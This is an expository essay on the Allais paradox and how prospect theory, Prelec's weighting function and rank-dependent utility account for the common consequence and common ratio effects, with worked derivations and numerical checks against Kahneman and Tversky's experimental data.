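# How prospect theory and rank-dependent utility explain the Allais paradox

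## The Allais choices and the rule they break

The Allais paradox is a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's preferences contradict expected utility theory, the standard account in economics of how a rational person decides under risk. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the choices in 1952 and published them in 1953. Decision theorists at first treated the paradox as a curiosity, but from the late 1970s it became a main reason for building rival theories. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people weight outcomes by a curved function of their probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. Three years later, the economist John Quiggin proposed a different version of the idea, rank-dependent utility, in which an outcome's weight also depends on how it ranks among the gamble's other outcomes.

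Allais wrote his choices in francs, with prizes of 100 million and 500 million. Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, converts these to roughly $285,000 and $1.4 million in the dollars of 1952. Later writers, among them Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, prefer round dollar amounts. In that version a person first chooses between:

- a safer option, $1 million for certain;
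- a riskier option, with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The same person then chooses between:

- a safer option, an 11% chance of $1 million and otherwise nothing;
- a riskier option, a 10% chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing.

Many people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. In the first, giving up a certain $1 million for a gamble looks reckless, even if the chance of getting nothing is only 1%. In the second, both options will probably pay nothing, and a 10% chance of winning looks much like an 11% chance, but $5 million looks much better than $1 million.

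Allais thought the pattern was reasonable. In *The Allais paradox* (2019), Mongin argues that Allais meant it as an argument about how a rational person may choose, and that it became known as an experimental finding only later. In his Nobel lecture, *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science* (1988), Allais called the paradox one "in appearance only" and attributed the choices to a preference for security in the neighbourhood of certainty. In 1952 he also surveyed about a hundred people with good training in probability. According to Mongin, 46% of the answers to the paradox violated expected utility theory. This figure is rough because Allais had no rigorous rule for selecting respondents and, when he published the results more than 25 years later, gave little beyond proportions and averages.

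### Why no utility function allows both choices

A *prospect* is a gamble with stated outcomes and probabilities. The notation (x, p) stands for a prospect that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, so the choice without a sure option is between ($1 million, 0.11) and ($5 million, 0.10). Expected utility theory gives each outcome x a number u(x), its utility. The *expected utility* of a prospect is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. A person who follows the theory picks the prospect with the highest expected utility.

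If a second million adds less utility than the first, the utility function u flattens as the amounts grow, and a person with such a function will often refuse a gamble in favour of a smaller sure sum. An expected-utility maximiser can therefore turn down the riskier option in the choice with the sure million, even though that option is worth $1.39 million on average. The refusal conflicts with expected utility theory only when it is combined with the other choice.

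Write the amounts in millions of dollars. Anyone who prefers the sure million must have

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

A preference for the 10% chance of $5 million over the 11% chance of $1 million means

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0),

and here subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

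0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

This is the reverse of the inequality above. The derivation holds for any shape of u, so a more sharply curved function cannot reconcile the two choices. If u(0) is set at zero, the choices require u(1)/u(5) to be both above and below 10/11.

We can see the cancellation by treating each option as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. Each row of this table shows what one option pays on each group of tickets.

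| Option | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, riskier | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second choice, riskier | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each choice, the 89 tickets pay the same whichever option one takes. Cover that column and the two choices become the same choice.

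Covering the column is justified by the *independence axiom*: a preference between two prospects must not change when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third prospect. Formally, someone who prefers P to Q must also prefer a mixture of P with probability α and R with probability 1 − α to the same mixture with Q in place of P, for any R and any α strictly between 0 and 1. In Allais's case, P is a sure $1 million, Q is a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and α is 0.11. R is $1 million in one choice and nothing in the other. Every expected-utility maximiser obeys the axiom, because R adds the same expected utility to both mixtures. Conversely, people whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy the axiom choose as if they were maximising expected utility.

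Machina gives the usual argument for the axiom as a story about a biased coin. You choose P or Q before the toss. If the coin lands heads you get the one you chose, and if it lands tails you get R either way. Your choice matters only on heads, when it is simply between P and Q, so it seems that R should not influence you. The American statistician Leonard Savage, one of the theory's main defenders, found this sort of reasoning decisive. He had made the Allais choices himself when he first saw the problem, but on reflection decided he had made a mistake. Most people do not change their minds as he did. Machina cites three experiments, from 1968 and 1974, in which subjects read arguments for and against the expected-utility answer. There was no predominant net swing towards that answer in any of them.

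### Kahneman and Tversky's problems

Mongin lists five studies from 1968 to 1979 that turned the paradox into a proper experimental result. Their violation rates range from 27% to 61%. Kahneman and Tversky found the highest rate, which Mongin considers less representative than the others because they chose their numbers so artfully. Even so, their problems are the ones that later theories have had to explain.

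The respondents were students and university faculty, most of them in Israel, who answered anonymous questionnaires of at most a dozen problems. All the choices were hypothetical. The researchers told respondents that there were no correct answers, and varied both the order of the problems and which option appeared on the left. The prizes were in Israeli pounds, when the median family took home about 3,000 a month.

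| Problem | Safer option | Riskier option | Respondents | Chose safer | Chose riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 for sure | 2,500 at 33%, 2,400 at 66%, nothing at 1% | 72 | 82% | 18% |
| 2 | 2,400 at 34% | 2,500 at 33% | 72 | 17% | 83% |
| 3 | 3,000 for sure | 4,000 at 80% | 95 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 3,000 at 25% | 4,000 at 20% | 95 | 35% | 65% |

Problems 1 and 2 have the same structure as Allais's own example, with a much smaller gap between the prizes. Removing a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options in Problem 1 gives Problem 2. In both problems the riskier option is worth nine pounds more on average than the safer one, but the majority chose the safer option in Problem 1 and the riskier one in Problem 2. For an expected-utility maximiser, the majority choice in Problem 1 requires 0.34 u(2,400) to be greater than 0.33 u(2,500), while the majority choice in Problem 2 requires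 it to be smaller. This reversal, which appears when a chance of the same outcome is removed from both options, is called the *common consequence effect*.

Kahneman and Tversky report that 61% of respondents made both majority choices. But if the same 72 people answered both problems, and 82% chose with the majority on one and 83% on the other, at least 65% must have made both majority choices. Kahneman and Tversky do not explain the discrepancy. It makes little difference to the argument, since most respondents broke the rule by either figure.

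Problems 3 and 4 are simpler, because each option has only one prize. Problem 4 divides the winning probabilities in Problem 3, 100% and 80%, by four. If u(0) is again zero, choosing the sure 3,000 implies that u(3,000)/u(4,000) is greater than 4/5, while choosing the 20% chance of 4,000 implies that it is less than 4/5. These choices also violate independence, because each option in Problem 4 is a 25% chance of the corresponding option in Problem 3, mixed with a 75% chance of nothing. This is the *common ratio effect*, the Allais reversal that appears when the winning probabilities of both options are multiplied by the same fraction. Allais published a more complicated example of it alongside the famous one, and Mongin notes that experiments generally find it more often than the common consequence effect.

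The Allais pattern also appears when the prizes are not money. Kahneman and Tversky asked 72 people to choose between a certain one-week tour of England and a 50% chance of a three-week tour of England, France and Italy, and 78% chose the one-week tour. When the chances fell to 10% for the one-week tour and 5% for the three-week tour, 67% chose the three-week tour.

Kahneman and Tversky defended asking about imaginary money on the ground that people often know how they would behave and have no special reason to disguise it. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, in *How Real is Hypothetical?* (2024), found more violations when the stakes rose, although one might expect large real prizes to make people more careful and the paradox to disappear. The violations might also reflect plain error. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) cites a count in which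 78% of 143 studies fitted the common ratio effect, but also results showing that randomness in choice can produce the effect even in an expected-utility maximiser.

Concluding that these answers violate the independence axiom also requires assuming that respondents treat a 25% chance of getting an 80% chance at a prize the same as a 20% chance at that prize. The assumption is needed because the axiom concerns mixtures, which are gambles whose prizes are other gambles, while respondents to Problem 4 saw only the final odds. Mongin points out that we cannot tell from the experiments alone whether people violated this assumption or the axiom.

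Another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems casts some doubt on the assumption. They described a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where the player would get either 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000. Players had to choose before the game began. The final odds are the same as in Problem 4, but 78% of 141 respondents chose the 3,000. When the game was presented in stages, most people chose as they had in Problem 3, which broadly fits the reasoning in the story of the coin. Most theorists have nevertheless kept the assumption and given up independence, partly because this makes the mathematics easier.

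### From the certainty effect to a weighting function

Kahneman and Tversky call the tendency to give a sure outcome more weight, relative to a probable one, than the probabilities warrant the *certainty effect*. It fits Problems 1 to 4, where the safer option loses most of its support once it is no longer certain. But it is a loose description, because it does not specify how much people overweight certainty or how they treat probabilities slightly below it. Mongin complains that the idea has basically remained intuitive, whereas the common consequence effect has a precise definition that experimenters can vary systematically.

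The appeal of a sure option also doesn't explain every case. Kahneman and Tversky offered 66 people a choice between a 90% chance of 3,000 and a 45% chance of 6,000, and 86% chose the 3,000. When the chances were 0.2% and 0.1%, 73% chose the 6,000. The first chance is twice the second in both problems, so this reversal is a common ratio effect, and neither problem includes a sure option.

Choices between losses are evidence against explaining the pattern by a general preference for safety or a dislike of widely spread outcomes, which would matter a great deal in Problem 3 and hardly at all in Problem 4. When Kahneman and Tversky turned the prizes of Problem 3 into losses, 92% of 95 respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. A person who simply liked safety would have taken the certain loss, which is also smaller than the gamble's average loss. Certainty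 seems to make good outcomes better and bad outcomes worse, as it would if it increased the number that multiplies an outcome's value.

Expected utility theory multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability. The explanations that follow replace the probability with a *decision weight*, which is derived from a *weighting function* w. This function increases with probability, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. If w(p) = p for every p, the result is expected utility again. If w is curved, equal changes in probability can change the weight by different amounts. In Allais's example, giving up the safer option lowers the chance of winning something by one percentage point, from 100% to 99% in one choice and from 11% to 10% in the other. Expected utility theory treats these two drops alike, but if w is steep enough just below certainty, the drop from 100% matters far more.

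The function w measures how much a stated probability contributes to the attraction of a prospect. A decision weight is not a mistaken belief about the odds. Someone may know that a fair coin lands heads half the time and still give a prize that depends on heads less than half the weight of a sure one.

Prelec (1998) observes in *The Probability Weighting Function* that a probability weighting function, w, is a prominent feature of both prospect theory and the rank-dependent models. The theories apply w to different probabilities. In the 1979 version of prospect theory, an outcome's weight is, in the basic case, w of that outcome's own probability. In the rank-dependent theories, the weight is the difference between two values of w: for a gain, w of the chance of getting at least that much, minus w of the chance of getting more.

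## Prospect theory of 1979 and separate probability weights

In the 1979 theory, people simplify the options before they weight any probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky call this phase *editing* and the next *evaluation*. During editing, people code outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they already own. They merge repeated outcomes, so two separate 25% chances of 200 become a 50% chance of 200. They also round awkward numbers, ignore extremely unlikely outcomes, cancel parts that the options share and discard any option that is plainly worse than another.

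Cancellation poses a problem because anyone who always cancelled the shared parts would obey the independence axiom and never make the Allais choices. In *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, a survey of the rival theories, Starmer (2000) accepts that cancelling amounts to applying the axiom, but notes that people do it only when the shared part stands out. In Problem 1 the safer option is described as 2,400 for sure, and the wording gives people no reason to split it into a 66% chance and a 34% chance of 2,400. Kahneman and Tversky had no formal account of what stands out, so they kept to choices whose edited form seemed clear. They therefore explain the paradox by how people evaluate the options.

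For a prospect that pays x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise nothing, the value is

V = w(p) v(x) + w(q) v(y).

The *value function* v gives the subjective value of a gain or loss, with v(0) = 0. Kahneman and Tversky assume that it flattens as gains or losses grow and is steeper for losses than for gains. The weight on y depends only on q, not on whether x is larger or smaller than y.

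Kahneman and Tversky give a different rule for prospects with two possible gains and no chance of nothing. People treat the smaller gain y as already theirs, so the value of the prospect is V = v(y) + w(p)[v(x) − v(y)], where p is the probability of the larger gain x. For example, a 25% chance of 400 with a 75% chance of 100 becomes a sure 100 plus a 25% chance of moving up to 400. The Allais choices do not need this second rule, because each option is either a sure sum or includes some chance of nothing.

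### What Problems 1 and 2 require of the curve

Most people in Problem 1 preferred a sure 2,400 to a 33% chance of 2,500 with a 66% chance of 2,400. Under the basic rule, this means

v(2,400) > w(0.66) v(2,400) + w(0.33) v(2,500).

Collecting the 2,400 terms on the left gives

[1 − w(0.66)] v(2,400) > w(0.33) v(2,500).

In Problem 2 most people preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400, so

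w(0.33) v(2,500) > w(0.34) v(2,400).

The quantity w(0.33) v(2,500) appears in both inequalities, which lets us join them:

[1 − w(0.66)] v(2,400) > w(0.34) v(2,400).

Dividing by v(2,400) leaves 1 − w(0.66) > w(0.34), or

w(0.66) + w(0.34) < 1.

The weights of the two probabilities add up to less than 1, although the probabilities themselves add up to 1. Kahneman and Tversky call this property *subcertainty* and propose that w(p) + w(1 − p) is below 1 for every p strictly between 0 and 1. The same steps with Allais's own numbers give w(0.89) + w(0.11) < 1.

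Subcertainty makes the two majority choices possible without guaranteeing them. If 2,500 were far more attractive than 2,400, people would gamble in both problems, and if it were barely more attractive they would gamble in neither. Both majority choices follow only when

w(0.33)/w(0.34) > v(2,400)/v(2,500) > w(0.33)/[1 − w(0.66)].

### What the common ratio effect adds

A curve can satisfy subcertainty and still fail to produce the common ratio effect. If w(p) = p², then w(p) + w(1 − p) is below 1 for every p between 0 and 1, exclusive, but cutting a probability by a fifth multiplies its weight by 0.64 whatever the starting probability. A person with this curve who prefers a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 must also prefer a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000.

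In Problem 3 the majority took the sure 3,000, so v(3,000) > w(0.80) v(4,000). Since w(1) = 1, we can write this as

w(0.80)/w(1) < v(3,000)/v(4,000).

In Problem 4 the majority preferred the 20% chance of 4,000, so w(0.20) v(4,000) > w(0.25) v(3,000), or

w(0.20)/w(0.25) > v(3,000)/v(4,000).

Together these give w(0.20)/w(0.25) > w(0.80)/w(1). The ratio of the probabilities is 0.8 on both sides, but the ratio of the weights is closer to 1 on the side where the probabilities are low. Kahneman and Tversky generalise this as *subproportionality*: for any p, and any q and r below 1,

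w(pq)/w(p) ≤ w(pqr)/w(pr).

Here q is the fixed ratio between the two probabilities, and r scales both down. Setting p = 1, q = 0.8 and r = 0.25 gives Problems 3 and 4. Prelec appeals to the ordinary intuition that certainty feels very different from a coin toss, while two chances in a million feel much the same as one.

The reversal without a sure option has the same structure. The chances of winning were 90% and 45% in Problem 7, and 0.2% and 0.1% in Problem 8, so the majority choices require w(0.001)/w(0.002) to exceed w(0.45)/w(0.90). Subproportionality can produce this pattern because it constrains the whole curve, including probabilities below certainty, where a bonus for certainty alone would have no effect.

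### One curve for both effects

Kahneman and Tversky drew a hypothetical curve in 1979 but gave no formula for it. Prelec later proposed one:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a), with a between 0 and 1.

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When a is 1, w(p) equals p. Lower values of a bend the curve into an *inverse-S shape*, steep near 0 and 1 and flatter between. These curves all cross the line w(p) = p at 1/e, about 0.37, so people overweight probabilities below that point and underweight those above it.

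The function is subproportional because a is below 1. The quantity −ln p can be treated as a distance from certainty, and cutting a probability by a fifth always adds the same amount to this distance. When the distance is raised to the power a, that addition makes less difference if the distance is already large, as it is for small probabilities. A cut of one fifth therefore reduces a small probability's weight by a smaller proportion than a large one's.

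Prelec derived the formula from an assumption about preferences. Suppose someone is indifferent between $10,000 for sure and a 1/2 chance of $30,000, and also between a 1/2 chance of $10,000 and a 1/6 chance of $30,000. Now suppose they must win twice in a row to get the prize, which squares every probability. We adjust the smaller prize until they are indifferent between having it for sure and a 1/4 chance of $30,000. Prelec assumes that they will then also be indifferent between a 1/4 chance of the adjusted prize and a 1/36 chance of $30,000. This assumption, extended to any number of wins in a row and combined with subproportionality and a few technical conditions, leads to the formula.

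We can test the function on Problems 3 and 4 with a = 0.65, the value Prelec uses as an illustration. We use the value function v(x) = x^0.88. The exponent is the median estimate from 25 graduate students in Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). The ratio v(3,000)/v(4,000) is then 0.75^0.88, or 0.776.

In Problem 3, w(0.80) is 0.686, so the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.686 of v(4,000). The sure 3,000 is worth more, at 0.776 of v(4,000). In Problem 4, w(0.20) is 0.256 and w(0.25) is 0.290. The 20% chance of 4,000 is therefore worth 0.256 of v(4,000), which is more than the 25% chance of 3,000, at 0.290 × 0.776, or 0.225. Both majority choices follow because v(3,000)/v(4,000), which is 0.776, lies between w(0.80), which is 0.686, and w(0.20)/w(0.25), which is 0.882.

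Kahneman and Tversky also turned the prizes of Problems 3, 4, 7 and 8 into losses. The table compares the majority choices with the same two functions, assuming that w and the exponent of v are the same for losses as for gains. The weight ratio is the weight of the less likely, larger amount divided by the weight of the more likely, smaller amount. The value ratio is the value of the smaller amount divided by the value of the larger.

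| Problem | Weight ratio | Value ratio | Majority choice, gains | Majority choice, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.686 | 0.776 | smaller amount, 80% | larger amount, 92% |
| 4 | 0.882 | 0.776 | larger amount, 65% | smaller amount, 58% |
| 7 | 0.531 | 0.543 | smaller amount, 86% | larger amount, 92% |
| 8 | 0.792 | 0.543 | larger amount, 73% | smaller amount, 70% |

The theory implies that people take the smaller of two gains and risk the larger of two losses when the weight ratio is below the value ratio, and do the reverse when it is above. All eight majorities fit, and all but the 58% are statistically significant at the 1% level. The ratios for Problem 7 are uncomfortably close, 0.531 against 0.543, given how strongly people agreed on that choice. In the loss version of Problem 3, the larger loss counts at 0.686 of its full value, so the gamble is less bad than losing 3,000 for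 sure.

The same functions also work for Problems 1 and 2. The weights w(0.66) and w(0.34) add up to 0.918, and the value ratio of 0.965 falls between the required limits of 0.795 and 0.981. The functions fail for Allais's own prizes. The weighting curve still satisfies subcertainty, but v($1 million)/v($5 million) would have to lie between 0.818 and 0.954, and x^0.88 gives 0.243. A person with this value function would choose the riskier option in both of Allais's choices, so the explanation works only if v flattens much more sharply over millions.

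The theory also covers behaviour that has little to do with the paradox, such as buying both lottery tickets and insurance. Kahneman and Tversky found that 72% of 72 people preferred a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 to a sure gain of 5. With losses, 83% preferred losing 5 for certain to a 0.1% risk of losing 5,000. Both preferences follow if people overweight small probabilities. On Prelec's curve, a 0.1% chance has a weight of 0.030, thirty times its probability. Kahneman and Tversky were less sure of the weighting curve's shape at the extremes, where they thought people either ignore a remote chance or exaggerate it.

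However, the common ratio evidence cannot favour the 1979 theory over its rank-dependent successors, because a prospect with a single prize has the value w(p) v(x) in all of these theories, as Prelec notes. The theories differ on prospects such as the riskier option in Problem 1, which has two prizes and a chance of nothing.

### Dominance and the editing reply

One prospect *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each payoff level, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. Choosing a dominated prospect is hard to defend on any view of risk, yet weighting each probability separately can assign the dominated prospect the higher value.

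A prospect that pays $100 with probability 5% and $99 with probability 5% is dominated by a 10% chance of $100, because half the winning tickets pay a dollar less. With Prelec's curve at a = 0.65, w(0.10) is 0.179 and w(0.05) is 0.130. The two 5% chances therefore have a total weight of 0.260, which makes the dominated prospect worth about 44% more. It would still be worth more if the $99 prize were cut to $34. If that prize were raised to $100, people would merge the two chances while editing, and the total weight would fall back to 0.179.

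Choosing a different curve would not remove the problem. Kahneman and Tversky show that the basic rule never favours a dominated prospect only if equal steps in probability add equal weight wherever they occur. In that case w is essentially a straight line, and the theory reduces to expected utility. Starmer credits the decision theorist Peter Fishburn with first noting the problem, in 1978, and reports that economists came to regard it as fatal. Machina wrote in 1983 that any such theory was "unacceptable as a descriptive or analytical model of behavior".

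Kahneman and Tversky reply that people look for dominated options while editing and reject them before any weighting takes place. Economists have found this rather ad hoc, but there is good evidence for it. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, argue that people obey dominance when it is transparent and often violate it otherwise. Starmer describes their demonstration, in which people chose between two boxes of coloured marbles and the colour drawn determined the payoff:

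| Box | 90% of marbles | 6% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominated | nothing | win $45 | win $30 | lose $15 | lose $15 |
| Dominant | nothing | win $45 | win $45 | lose $10 | lose $15 |

With a separate colour for each column, all 88 respondents chose the dominant box. The researchers then merged colours with the same payoff within each box. The dominated box now had two winning colours and one losing colour, while the dominant box had one winning colour and two losing ones. The odds had not changed, but 58% chose the dominated box. *Risky decision making* (2016) describes a similar case without losses. Many undergraduates prefer a gamble with an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12 to one with a 90% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12, although the second dominates the first.

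These results fit a theory in which people respect dominance only when they notice it. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged in 1992 that their revised theory, which satisfies dominance automatically, can no longer explain such choices.

Editing still leaves indirect violations. Add an 8% chance of $150 to the earlier example. Measured against the value of a sure $100, the three prospects come out as follows:

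- 5% for $100 and 5% for $99: 0.259
- 8% for $150: 0.230
- 10% for $100: 0.179

A person who follows the theory chooses the split prospect over the chance of $150, and the chance of $150 over the 10% chance of $100. Neither comparison involves dominance, so editing does not settle either choice. When offered the 10% chance of $100 against the split prospect, the same person notices that the 10% chance dominates and takes it, so the three choices form a cycle. Quiggin called this an "undesirable result", and many economists agreed. Starmer tested for such cycles in an experiment, reported in *Cycling with Rules of Thumb* (1999), and found strong evidence of them. If that result holds up, predicting these cycles is one of the theory's more surprising successes.

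Kahneman and Tversky called violations of dominance and circular preferences "normatively unacceptable" and thought that people would normally correct them on noticing them. Their theory describes what people choose when they have no chance to notice. The unanimous answers to the first marble problem support this view of dominance. The Allais choices seem different, since most people stand by them even after reading the arguments against them.

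The basic rule also becomes implausible as the number of outcomes grows. Kahneman and Tversky stated it for at most two non-zero outcomes and thought the extension to more was straightforward. But in a lottery with a 5% chance of each whole-dollar prize from $82 to $100 and a 5% chance of nothing, the nineteen prizes have a total weight of about 2.47. Separate weighting therefore makes the lottery worth more than a sure $200, twice its top prize. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1992 that one could keep the editing phase and rescale the weights to add up to 1. They instead adopted Quiggin's approach, which applies w to cumulative probabilities and solves both problems.

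## Rank-dependent utility, cumulative prospect theory and the fitted curves

Quiggin, then a civil servant in Canberra working on an honours thesis, began by trying to repair a theory that Handa had published in 1977. Like the basic rule of prospect theory from 1979, Handa's theory allowed violations of dominance. Quiggin (2022) recalls in *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty* that the crucial idea was to make an outcome's weight depend on its rank as well as its probability.

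Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, describes a worker whose annual wage is equally likely to be any amount, to the cent, from $20,000.01 to $21,000.00. The worker also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning a job that pays $1 million a year. The chance of earning exactly $20,439.72 is also 1 in 100,000, so a theory that weights each probability separately must give the two outcomes the same weight. Quiggin thought it reasonable to treat them differently, because one is extreme and the other is in the middle of the range.

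### The rank-dependent rule

Take a prospect with outcomes x, y and z, ranked from the best down, whose probabilities p, q and r add up to 1. Its value is

V = w(p) v(x) + [w(p + q) − w(p)] v(y) + [1 − w(p + q)] v(z).

The weight on y, for instance, is w(p + q) − w(p), where p + q is the chance of getting at least y and p is the chance of getting more. Each value of w added in one weight is subtracted in the next, except w(1), which equals 1, so the weights add up to 1 for any curve.

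Rearranging the terms shows why the rule respects dominance:

V = v(z) + w(p + q)[v(y) − v(z)] + w(p)[v(x) − v(y)].

The person is sure of at least z, has a p + q chance of moving up to at least y, and has a p chance of moving up again to x. Since w is increasing, each move gets at least as much weight in a dominating prospect, and at least one gets more. Kahneman and Tversky's special 1979 rule for prospects with two gains and no chance of receiving nothing is the two-outcome case of this expression.

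In the earlier example, a 5% chance of $100 with a 5% chance of $99 seemed better than a 10% chance of $100. On Prelec's curve with a = 0.65, the $100 prize still has a weight of 0.130, but the $99 prize now has only 0.179 − 0.130, or 0.049. The weights total 0.179, the same as for the 10% chance of $100, but some of that weight is on $99, so the split prospect is correctly worth slightly less. The weights in the lottery with nineteen prizes now total 0.865 instead of 2.47, so it can no longer be worth more than its top prize.

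Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, argues that the rank-dependent rule is the natural way to treat probabilities, given how expected utility treats money. We can draw a prospect as a row of columns, each as tall as its outcome and as wide as its probability, with the best outcome on the left. Expected utility theory transforms the whole height of each column. The rank-dependent rule similarly transforms the whole distance from the left end of the row to the column's right edge, whereas the older theories transformed each column's width separately.

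Quiggin himself ranked outcomes from worst to best and applied a function f to the chance of getting at most a given amount. Wakker shows that this makes no difference to the choices the theory allows. To convert f to w, we set w(p) = 1 − f(1 − p).

Quiggin's original axioms kept independence only for 50–50 mixtures of ranked prospects, which forced f(1/2), and therefore w(1/2), to equal 1/2. Later versions dropped this restriction. His derivation also had a flaw: one axiom was too weak to ensure that the weighting function never decreases. Quiggin and Wakker (1994) fixed this in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* with a minor change to the axioms. Several other people found the same formula independently, including Allais, who published a version in 1987.

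### What the Allais choices require

With amounts in millions of dollars and v(0) = 0, preferring the sure million means

v(1) > w(0.10) v(5) + [w(0.99) − w(0.10)] v(1),

or, with the v(1) terms collected on the left,

[1 − w(0.99) + w(0.10)] v(1) > w(0.10) v(5).

Preferring the riskier option in the other choice means w(0.10) v(5) > w(0.11) v(1). Joining the two inequalities and dividing by v(1) gives 1 − w(0.99) + w(0.10) > w(0.11), or

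1 − w(0.99) > w(0.11) − w(0.10).

Raising a probability from 99% to 100% must add more decision weight than raising it from 10% to 11%. For Problems 1 and 2, the same derivation gives 1 − w(0.99) > w(0.34) − w(0.33). As with subcertainty, the prizes must also have suitable values.

The curve w(p) = p² cannot produce the common ratio effect, as we have seen, but it easily meets Allais's condition, with 0.0199 on the left and 0.0021 on the right. A curve can satisfy one requirement and fail the other because the common consequence effect depends on differences between weights, while the common ratio effect depends on their ratios.

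A weighting curve need not be an inverse S to allow both effects. The curve w(p) = p/(2 − p) underweights every probability between 0 and 1 and gets steeper as p rises. It gives the last hundredth of probability, from 99% to 100%, a weight of 0.0198, compared with 0.0056 for the hundredth between 10% and 11%. It also gives w(0.20)/w(0.25) = 0.778 and w(0.80) = 0.667, so it allows the common ratio effect in Problems 3 and 4.

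The case for a steep start near zero needs other evidence. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment that Prelec reported in 1990. Most respondents preferred a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. Most also preferred a 1% chance of $30,000 with a 32% chance of $20,000 to a 34% chance of $20,000. The second choice adds a 32% chance of $20,000 to both options of the first. Under the rank-dependent rule, the reversal requires w(0.02) − w(0.01) to exceed w(0.34) − w(0.33), which rules out any curve that gets steeper throughout.

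### Cumulative prospect theory and the 1992 estimates

Tversky and Kahneman combined Quiggin's rule with the reference point of their earlier theory and called the result *cumulative prospect theory*. It applies the rank-dependent rule to gains and losses separately, with a weighting curve for each. The weight on a loss depends on the probability of losing at least that much and the probability of losing more. All the Allais prizes are gains, so for those choices the theory is the same as rank-dependent utility.

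To estimate the curves, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students with no special training in decision theory, each of whom attended three one-hour sessions. A computer showed a prospect with two outcomes, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, together with seven sure amounts. The student chose between the prospect and each amount, then did the same with seven new amounts that were closer together. The point where the student switched gave the prospect's cash equivalent, the sure amount that seemed just as good. The study used 28 prospects with gains, 28 with losses, and a few more problems that mixed the two.

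They fitted the value function v(x) = x^α for gains and the weighting function

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g).

When g is 1, w(p) equals p. The median estimates for gains were g = 0.61 and α = 0.88. For losses the exponent was also 0.88, but g was 0.69, which makes the weighting function slightly less curved. Losses counted 2.25 times as much as equal gains.

The following table compares the students' median cash equivalents for chances of winning $100 with the values that the median estimates imply.

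| Chance of $100 | Median cash equivalent | Implied by the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14 | $10 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 |
| 50% | $36 | $37 |
| 75% | $52 | $53 |
| 95% | $78 | $77 |

Close agreement is expected because these answers were among the data used to make the estimates. Individual answers were much noisier than the medians. When students valued the same prospect in two sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55.

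The experiment does support separate curves for gains and losses. In standard rank-dependent utility, a person who weights an even chance of a gain below one half must weight an even chance of a loss above one half. The estimates put both weights below one half for all 25 students. These estimates also conflict with Quiggin's original requirement that w(1/2) equal 1/2.

### The 1992 curve on the Allais choices

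None of the fitted data came from Allais problems, so we can use these problems as a fresh test. For each pair of choices, the table shows the ratio of the larger prize's value to the smaller prize's value needed to produce the Allais pattern under the curve with g = 0.61, and the ratio given by v(x) = x^0.88.

| Pair of choices | Required multiple | Actual multiple | Pattern predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
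| Problems 1 and 2 (2,400 or 2,500) | 1.016 to 1.265 | 1.037 | yes |
| Problems 3 and 4 (3,000 or 4,000) | 1.115 to 1.646 | 1.288 | yes |
| Problems 7 and 8 (3,000 or 6,000) | 1.509 to 1.801 | 1.840 | no |
| Allais ($1 million or $5 million) | 1.048 to 1.475 | 4.12 | no |

The model's success in predicting Problems 1 and 2 from cash equivalents of quite different prospects is real but narrow. In Problem 2, it puts the riskier option only about 2% ahead, yet 83% of respondents chose that option. In Problem 7, it wrongly favours the riskier option by a small margin. Lowering the exponent from 0.88 to 0.84 would correct this and keep the predictions in the first two rows correct.

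The model fails on Allais's own prizes, as Prelec's curve did with the same value function, and no small adjustment will fix it. The curve easily meets the condition on w, since the last hundredth of probability has a weight of 0.088 and the hundredth between 10% and 11% has a weight of 0.009. But the model values the riskier option in the first choice as highly as a sure $1.58 million, which is more than its average payout of $1.39 million. It gives the 10% chance of $5 million a weight of 0.186, almost twice its probability. It also treats $5 million as more than four times as valuable as $1 million, so the 1% chance of nothing matters little by comparison.

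Tversky and Kahneman endorse the curve only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and the calculation uses w(0.99), but this extrapolation does not explain the failure. The curve gives w(0.95) = 0.793, and w(0.99) cannot be lower, so the last 0.01 of probability can have a weight of at most 0.207. Even at that weight, the model predicts a preference for the sure $1 million only if $5 million is at most 2.11 times as valuable as $1 million. The success on Problem 1 is also unlikely to depend on the extrapolation, because there the last 0.01 needs a weight of only a little over 0.012.

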